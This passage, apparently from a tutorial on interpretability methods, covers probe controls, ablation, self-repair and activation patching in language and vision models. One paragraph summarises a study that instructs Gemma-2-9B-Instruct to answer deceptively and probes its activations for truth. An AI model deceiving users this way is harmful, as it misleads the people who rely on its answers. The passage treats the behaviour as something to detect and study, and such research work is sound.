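The classic control replaces the real labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points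 for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the MLP, which could therefore have got nearly all of its score by memorising words.

Random-label accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it drops substantially when the activations come from an untrained network, presumably because words are harder to recognise from them. This affects comparisons between layers. In ELMo, the first layer gave slightly better accuracy on real tags than the second, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

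Current studies design the random labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts success but nothing else in the state does. The real probes outscored the control probes by about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

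A regression from the raw inputs helps detect a different error, crediting the network with information that was already easy to read from its input. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes a language model for which of ten emotions a text describes. The best probe, on layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time, against 10% by chance. Accuracy fell to 10.6% when the researchers shuffled the training labels, so the probe had found a real relationship between the activations and the emotions. But a regression on word frequencies alone reached 54.6%. Vocabulary therefore accounted for most of the probe's accuracy, and the network's processing added nine points. For images and video, the equivalent is a probe on simple pixel statistics. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests whether video models represent having seen enough to answer a question. Probes on only brightness, contrast and motion scored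 between 0.58 and 0.66 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

The remaining control is to probe the same architecture before training, when its weights are random. A wide enough random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some weighted sum of its units will come close to almost any smooth function of those inputs. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, demonstrated this in a simulation where they passed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then an MLP, and probed the MLP's features for the variables. By a width of about 100, probes on an untrained MLP reached an R² close to 1, as good as on a trained one.

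They also ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the variables. With 1,024 units, the two variables accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on its weights, but only about 20% in an untrained one. Pretrained image models fell between the two on this and related measures. A variable can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance, since in a network that tracks many things, each will account for only a small share.

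### Readable and used

Controls can show that the network has made a quantity readable, but not that the network uses it. Darade and Thorat insisted on this distinction for their base-digit network, and several recent studies have compared probes and interventions on the same activations.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images. Such a model treats each patch of an image as a token and has an extra token, called CLS, that gathers information about the whole image for the final answer. In one experiment, the source image contained objects A and B, and the base image contained only A. Huang and Chang copied the activation at A's token from the source to the base. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2 even though A was in both images, so the token must have carried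 information about the rest of the source image.

Linear probes gave almost the opposite results from patching. They read the total count from object tokens only weakly in the middle layers, where patching those tokens worked, and with over 90% accuracy in the final layers, where patching them had no effect. The count could be read from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS in the middle layers, so a patched CLS value doesn't persist, and that this transfer is over by the final layers, so the count in the object tokens is no longer used. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, though in a single model. With three or four objects, patching often moved the count only part of the way, which fits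 the weak probe scores.

A probe's direction can also be tested by removing it. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by revising two internal states, a high-level one and a low-level one, over 16 rounds. For Sudoku, they trained linear probes to tell whether the digit currently in a cell broke the row, column or box rule. On the high-level state, accuracy rose from about 74% in the first round to about 88% in the last. MLP probes did hardly any better on Sudoku, though on mazes they gained up to 17.4 points when reading the low-level state. Rodrigues and Kang then deleted each linear probe's direction from the state,

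h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. This did no more damage than deleting random directions. Setting the whole high-level state to zero in every round, by contrast, cut the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, from 81.8%.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model's computation doesn't depend on the probe directions. The model may still use information about broken rules, because a layer can store the same information in more than one direction, as Jiang (2026) had explained a few months earlier in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can recover y exactly from the second copy, and so can the rest of the network. Jiang tested small networks on three tasks, including parity (determining whether a string of bits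 contains an odd number of 1s). After the deletion, refitted probes almost always recovered the original accuracy.

Jiang therefore deleted one direction, fitted a new probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On parity and a task about composing permutations, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions removed under 4%. These networks therefore depended on the information the probes read. The one clear exception was a network that still solved parity perfectly after 23 directions had been deleted and new probes did no better than chance. Either it didn't need the variable at that layer or it had a copy that linear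 probes can't find.

Rodrigues and Kang's data are consistent with the network holding multiple copies of a variable. When they refitted a Sudoku probe with a different random seed, the new direction had a cosine of only about 0.71 with the old one, an angle of roughly 45°. Refitting several maze probes with accuracies around 80% gave nearly unrelated directions each time. Such a probe has found only one of many directions from which the variable can be read, so we learn little about the variable by deleting that direction.

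In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a single probe direction. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used the probe to read from layer 20 whether a statement was true. They then broke the activations down with an SAE of 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in the feature. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

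Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed about 1%. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's output much more than the model's answers.

The study's results are less damaging to probes than its title suggests. Deleting the entire probe direction reversed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did matter, but the features that aligned best with it did not explain its effect. Alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution,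 removing them reversed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as deleting the whole direction. The reversals went mostly from "True" to "False" and accuracy did not improve, so removing the features made the model less inclined to say "True" rather than more honest.

### Why correlated activations mislead a probe

A probe is fitted to predict a target, so it can use any activation that correlates with that target. When a network has computed a quantity, many activations often correlate with it, but later layers read only some of them. Suppose later layers read u, which equals the target z plus noise with variance 0.01, and nothing reads v, which equals exactly 0.01z. Least squares puts a weight of 100 on v and none on u, and predicts z perfectly. Changing the activations along that probe's direction changes only v, so the output stays the same. Ridge regression penalizes large weights. If z has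 variance 1 and λ/n is 0.01, it puts weights of about 0.98 on u and 0.02 on v. The resulting probe predicts z slightly less accurately, but changing the activations along its direction mostly changes u, which the network uses.

Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and recorded the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name. They then fitted probes for the year of birth. To test a direction, they took two people born in different decades, a base and a source, and replaced the component of the base activation along that direction with the source's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should change to the source's. They compared the probes with DAS, which learns a direction from the results of such interventions instead of from labels.

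| Direction | Probe's prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The prediction errors are scaled so that always guessing the average gives 1. The intervention errors are in squared decades, and 13.7 is the error with no intervention. So intervening with the probe that predicted birth years best had no effect on the model's answers, while intervening with the ridge probe worked nearly as well as DAS. An angle of 26° is an imperfect match but much closer than chance, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

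When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's error was 0.05 on the prompts used for fitting and 0.38 on the others, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. Testing on new data revealed the problem here, but not in their other experiment. That experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states, for which the ideal predictions are known exactly. The least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet the direction it found had virtually no effect on the output. This was true even when they fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error can't be the cause. The direction did correlate with the target, much as v does in the example above.

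A ridge penalty doesn't guarantee that a probe finds the right direction either. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by trying about a dozen values and keeping the one whose probe did best under intervention. In both experiments, prediction error on the fitting data only rose with λ, so choosing the closest fit would have meant using no penalty. On held-out data, the ridge probe did better than least squares in Llama-2-7B, but not in the small transformer. Even the chosen ridge direction left about half of the original error in Llama-2-7B, the only language model they tested. Their theory covers numerical targets, but logistic probes show a similar instability. Tiwari and colleagues considered a logistic probe for truth and rejected it because the features it weighted most changed with the strength of the penalty. The top 30 features under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with the top 30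 under no penalty, though training accuracy stayed at 98% or above.

### What probes are good for

Probes are still useful, in large part because they need little computation. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a comparison of ways to classify a model's inputs and outputs, multiplies each token's activation vector by one list of weights and averages the results. With a residual stream of 4,096 entries, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while running a second language model as the classifier takes billions. A probe can detect something as long as the correlation it uses holds up in practice, even if the network doesn't rely on the probe's direction.

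Probes are most useful for narrowing the search for an algorithm. Researchers can probe for any number of targets using one set of recorded activations, whereas each intervention needs a new run of the network. But probes narrow the search only roughly. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang's probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A researcher using only probes would also have missed the middle-layer object tokens in Huang and Chang's counting model.

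Some probe directions do pass causal tests, including the truth direction in Gemma and the ridge direction for birth years. The birth-year case also shows how much labels can help in finding such a direction. The ridge probes were trained on recorded activations and birth years, and interventions were used only to choose among a dozen trained probes, whereas DAS started from a random direction and trained it on interventions.

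## Ablation: which parts the behaviour needs

Deleting a probe's direction, as Rodrigues and Kang did in their Sudoku network, is a small ablation. More often, researchers overwrite the output of a whole neuron, attention head or MLP layer and measure how much worse the network does. If m is the measure, averaged over a set of inputs, a is the part's activation and ã is its replacement, then

effect = m(network) − m(network with a := ã)

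If ablating a head lowers the average logit difference from 4 to 1, the effect is 3. A negative effect means the part was lowering the right answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's. The definition does not specify ã, and different choices of ã can lead to different conclusions about the same part.

### What to put in place of the activation

No value stands for "nothing here" in a transformer, because later layers read whatever numbers they find. Researchers use four replacement rules:

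- zero: ã = 0
- mean: ã = [a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ)] / n
- resample: ã = a(x′), where x′ is another input
- optimal: ã = the constant c that gives the lowest average loss when a := c

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero, which removes everything the part contributes, including any fixed amount it adds on every input. This tests whether the network can work without that output. But the part may never output zero in normal use, and that unusual value alone may disrupt later layers.

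Mean and resample ablation are narrower because they remove the information that varies across inputs and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains. Both test whether the behaviour depends on how the part's activation changes from input to input. A resampled value has the advantage that the network actually produced it, but it also carries information about the other input. In one of the paper's examples, a model names which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy near the 33% expected from guessing. Resampling from prompts about athletes in other sports reduced it to 0%, because the replacements pointed to a wrong answer.

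The optimal constant is the one that increases the loss least when it replaces the part's output. Researchers use it to test how well the rest of the network can do when that output carries no information about the input.

Zero and mean ablation can give different results even in a network with two units. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when u + v − 6 is above zero and "no" otherwise. Unit u is 5 on every input. Unit v is 0 on the half of the inputs where the correct output is "no", and 3 on the half where the correct output is "yes". The table gives the value of u + v − 6 in each case.

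| | v = 0 (answer should be "no") | v = 3 (answer should be "yes") | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | −1 | 2 | 100% |
| u set to zero | −6 | −3 | 50% |
| u set to its mean, 5 | −1 | 2 | 100% |
| v set to zero | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| v set to its mean, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Under zero ablation the two units matter equally, but under mean ablation only v matters. Both results are correct, because the network needs u as it would need a bias, even though u carries no information about the input. The mean result is therefore more useful for finding the variables of an algorithm, and the zero result for deciding whether to delete u to save memory.

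Even when a network's design is known, its circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a network that the compiler Tracr had built to compute what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which don't change from input to input, so it is part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer and found that three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the right answer and had all three methods ablate connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

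### Removing a part and keeping only a part

A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. If two units both hold the answer and the output needs only one of them, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. The reverse is true if the output needs both.

Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set that contains the same number of parts of each type:

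necessity = [accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit] / accuracy of the full model

If the model gets 90% right when intact, 81% with the random set removed and 36% with the circuit removed, then necessity is (81 − 36)/90, or 0.5.

Researchers usually score sufficiency as faithfulness. In the version that Arora and colleagues use,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

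where m(M) is the full model's result, m(C) the result with everything outside the circuit set to its mean, and m(∅) the result with everything set to its mean. With logit differences of 4, 3.3 and 0.5, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. Arora and colleagues also apply this kind of score to the model with the circuit removed, and call the result completeness. It should be close to 0. If it were 0.4, the parts outside the circuit could still produce 40% of the behaviour without it, so the circuit would be missing something.

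The score depends on which components the researchers leave intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* uses the same ratio for circuits of MLP neurons. Its circuit runs keep every attention head and every MLP neuron before layer 16 intact, but its baseline ablates all of them, so a circuit with no neurons could score above zero.

### How far a faithfulness score can move

The most studied circuit in any language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to pick the recipient's name in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". Its discoverers reported that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. They mean-ablated whole attention heads and counted each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. In 2024, Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Ablating connections between parts, instead of whole parts,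 raised the score substantially. When they did this and kept to the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produced a larger logit difference than the full model. Resampling instead of mean ablation lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

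The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The circuit's discoverers had averaged first, which gave the lower score for their circuit too. On single prompts the score varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

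More recent work has found the same instability elsewhere. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the share of predictions that a circuit preserved varied by thirty points depending on whether the rest of the model was set to zero, set to its mean or resampled. Zero gave the highest score. Most of what a model writes into the residual stream at a given position works against the token it predicts, so setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes those contributions and inflates the score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar case in Llama-3B, where one selection of heads scored well when the rest were set to zero, but removing that selection did much less damage than removing the circuit.

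Comparisons between circuits can also depend on the replacement rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits do better on the band of inputs from which researchers extracted them. Under resample ablation, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on those inputs in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it vanished. A faithfulness score reported without its replacement rule is therefore close to meaningless, and a conclusion that holds under only one rule may be a result of the replacement values.

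### Circuits that are necessary for everything

A transistor in a microprocessor's clock is necessary for every program the chip runs, but knowing this doesn't explain any of them. Li and Subramani looked for units that are similarly necessary across tasks in language models. They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its inputs.

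They measured consistency as the share of a single input's units that belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit with accuracy after removing the circuits of other tasks:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

The two figures in each cell below come from two fast methods of estimating a unit's effect.

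| Units | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs, but removing a task's own circuit did little more damage than removing another task's, because the circuits overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one input to the next. SAE features, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like neurons.

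In one exception, removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some task-specific mechanisms do exist at that scale. But the two estimation methods often disagreed about which components mattered. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method can therefore affect which components a circuit includes more than the choice of task does.

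These results held up when Li and Subramani replaced zero ablation with mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two rules had a correlation of 0.97. The choice of rule may have mattered less here because their tests remove a small set of units, while the unstable faithfulness tests overwrite nearly all the others.

### Self-repair

An ablation's effect measures the part's contribution only if the rest of the network behaves as before, and often it doesn't. Suppose a researcher ablates a head that normally writes the answer into the residual stream. Later parts read the stream, so their outputs change too. Some write more in favour of the answer, and others that had been writing against it do so less. This happens within a single run, without retraining. The final output barely changes, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the head hardly mattered.

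*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the GPT-2 small circuit. Three heads, the primary name movers, normally copy the right name to the output. The circuit's discoverers had also identified eight backup name movers that take over when the primary ones are missing. The table shows how much each group of heads directly contributed to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, before and after Gong and colleagues set the primary heads to zero.

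| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads account for most of the logit difference but not all of it, so the columns don't add up exactly. Ablating the primary heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, about a ninth of what they had been contributing directly. The backup heads made up less than half of the loss. The other heads, which as a group had opposed the right name, made up slightly more than the backups did.

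Ablating both groups together reveals the redundancy. Removing the three primary heads worsens performance by 0.28 and removing the eight backups worsens it by 0.30, but removing all eleven worsens it by 1.30. That is nearly twice 0.67, the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. This explains part of self-repair, but when Gong and colleagues held the scale at its original value, the backups still kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

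### Looking for backups with the primary parts removed

Measuring one part at a time in an intact network can miss a backup completely. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction. In simplified form, let

output = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary part is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the same for the backup. The output is 1 with both present, 1 with either one removed, and 0 with both removed. A third unit, n, doesn't appear in the formula at all. In the intact network, removing b and removing n have the same effect, which is none, and the gradients for both are zero. Only after the primary part has gone does removing b make a difference.

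Conditional co-ablation therefore measures each candidate twice. For a candidate u and a set of primary parts S, the score is

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

In the construction, b scores 1 and n scores 0. A part that is equally important in both conditions also scores 0, because the method is meant to find parts that have become more important. The method measures the size of an effect over the whole next-token distribution, so researchers don't need to specify the right answer.

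Gong and colleagues excluded the three primary heads of GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141. They scored each ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. They repeated the test with several replacement rules, including one that replaces activations with random noise of the same mean and spread.

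| AUC for the eight known backups | Zero | Mean | Resample | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The conditional ranking depended on which heads were removed but hardly on the choice of rule. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. They also tested whether the top eight heads in the ranking carried out the repair, by removing the primary heads and holding those eight at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

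With only 8 known backups among 141 heads, a ranking can have an AUC of 0.94 and still be imprecise at the top. Four of the known backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20. The researcher also has to know the primary parts already. Backups are known only for this circuit, so elsewhere Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with how much of the repair each head accounted for, which they measured by holding that head fixed. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but its average was a weak 0.12.

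GPT-2's backup heads are also easier to find than the construction suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed the primary heads' activity in the intact model identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. But when the primary heads were removed too, removing the top eight heads from that ranking reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less well than removing the conditional method's top eight did.

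### Repair or the release of opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts follow the same rule before and after an ablation. On their account, the ablation only changes the input to these parts and doesn't switch them on.

Their main task is judging statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each of four language models, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry roughly half of the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

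λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, moving it past the false statement's value. The false statement gets a dose of 2, which strengthens its signal for "false". If the activations are 5 and 4, the doses are −9 and 9. Zero ablation is therefore a different intervention on every input. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but in the experiments it reached 5.1 in size on some pairs. Resampling from a balanced set of statements roughly amounts to leaving the signal alone or reversing it with equal probability.

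Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the right verdict at different doses. Between −1 and 1 the results were close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A part with a negative γ is called a counterweight, because it moves against the core. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of about −1.8 and a γ of about −1.2. Its contribution is −3.0 in the intact model and −1.8 when the core is at the midpoint. This rise of 1.2 looks like repair, but the neuron still opposes the right answer.

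Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, all seven with negative slopes. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance in each of the four larger models. Slightly curved fits did even better, so the evidence for a gradual response rather than a sudden switch is stronger than the evidence for an exactly straight line.

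Although the two groups use different terms, both find that a part's effect depends on the state of other parts, so both measure that effect inside the altered network. Both also find that the response is gradual. When Gong and colleagues turned the primary heads down in four equal steps, the further loss from removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

They differ over whether the backups are dormant in the intact model. A straight line doesn't show which is right, since b's contribution in the construction above, 1 − q, is also a straight line. The contribution before the ablation is more informative. GPT-2's backups were already adding 0.57 in favour of the right name, so as a group they were neither fully dormant nor opposed to it. The other heads, at −0.77, fit released opposition better. Because Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by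 its slope alone, the term also covers a head that helps a little at first and more later, which Gong and colleagues would call a backup.

The results for head 6 in layer 10 conflict, but the experiments aren't equivalent. Gong and colleagues present the head as a typical backup, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero, but they altered only two of the three primary heads and measured the head's total effect. They also accept that some parts may activate only under ablation.

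*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the answer almost completely stopped doing so. The experimenters then removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed the answer less, consistent with released opposition, but the backup heads did not contribute more. In that model, at least, losing the direct signal isn't enough to explain the backup heads' response.

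## Activation patching: which parts carry which information

A part of a network usually carries several pieces of information, and ablation removes them together. For example, when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect that the prompt is in English, that it names a landmark, which landmark it names, and that a location comes next. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that activation patching lets researchers choose which of these to change. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, while patching in activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests for the language.

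### The procedure and the score

A patching experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the source input and store its activations.
2. Run the base input and record the output.
3. Run the base input again, overwrite one activation with its stored source value, and let the network recompute everything that depends on it.

Researchers then measure how far the output moved towards the source's answer. With LD as the logit difference between the base's answer and the source's,

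effect = [LD(patched) − LD(base)] / [LD(source) − LD(base)]

Suppose the base is the Colosseum prompt, the source is the Louvre prompt, and LD is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". LD is 4 on the base and −6 on the source. If patching the residual stream at the landmark's last token in layer 5 lowers LD to −3, the effect is (−3 − 4)/(−6 − 4), or 0.7. If patching one MLP layer's output at the same token gives an LD of 3.5, the effect is 0.05. An effect of 0 means LD stayed at its base value, and 1 means it reached its source value. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible.

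The researcher repeats the third run for each part of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to heads and MLPs, and finally to the connections between them. Patching finds only parts that respond to what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not the parts that make the model answer with a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

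### Restoring a working run and corrupting one

Often the model shows the behaviour on only one of the two inputs. In denoising, researchers copy an activation from the run with the behaviour into the run without it, to test whether the information in that activation is enough on its own to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the behaviour needs that information when the rest of the information is intact.

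The two directions of patching can lead to different conclusions about whether a part matters. Suppose a part C computes either "A and B" or "A or B", where A and B are both 1 in the working run and both 0 in the failing run. The table shows the value of C after patching only A.

| | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising A in the failing run | stays 0 | rises to 1 |
| Noising A in the working run | falls to 0 | stays 1 |

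Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND, and denoising finds both inputs of an OR. Anyone who uses only one will miss one of the two arrangements. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This is wrong for an AND, where denoising A alone changes nothing even though A is one of the two inputs C requires.

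Denoising can also miss a component that the answer depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's stored value already reflects the head's output in the working run. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because "Peace" is still missing.

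### Patching a single path

Patching an activation normally affects everything computed after it. Suppose part A is 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input, and part B copies A. If a network's output is 3B, A affects it only through B. If the output is 2A + B, A contributes 2 directly and 1 through B. Patching A raises the output from 0 to 3 in both networks, so the result doesn't distinguish them.

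Path patching separates the two cases by sending the new value to only one chosen receiver. If only the output receives the patched A, while B keeps its base value, the output stays at 0 in the 3B network and rises to 2 in the other. In a transformer, the receiver can be the query, key or value of a single attention head. The head compares a query from its own position with keys from that position and earlier ones to determine where to attend, then moves a value from there. Path patching can change what an earlier head contributes to the query, the key or the value alone.

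### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part and every prompt, which is slow for models with tens of thousands of neurons in a layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects on a prompt from the gradient, the slope of the output score with respect to each activation. If M is the score, a the base activation and δ the source activation minus the base activation, then

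M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

One backward pass gives the gradient of the score with respect to every part's activation. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the source and base activations estimates the effect of patching that part. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly between the two activations, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose an activation a is 0 on the base and 5 on the source, and the score is ReLU(a − 2). The true effect is 3, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. The slopes at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6, and 0.6 × 5 gives the correct effect of 3.

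*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error of the plain gradient estimate on fourteen combinations of model and task. On the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. The error came mostly from how later layers responded to the patch, so the patched part alone didn't predict it. In the GPT-2 small circuit described below, the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 was 4.4 times too small, and the head ranked 27th instead of 7th.

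Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for the curvature of M and can apply it in several small steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on choosing a name. On recalling facts, where the estimates were worst, five steps cut the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

Another remedy is to run a few exact patches and use them to learn the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign, and that a part's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in each head's average effect by 75–79%. They caution that accurate estimates for single parts do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test patches many parts together.

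### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

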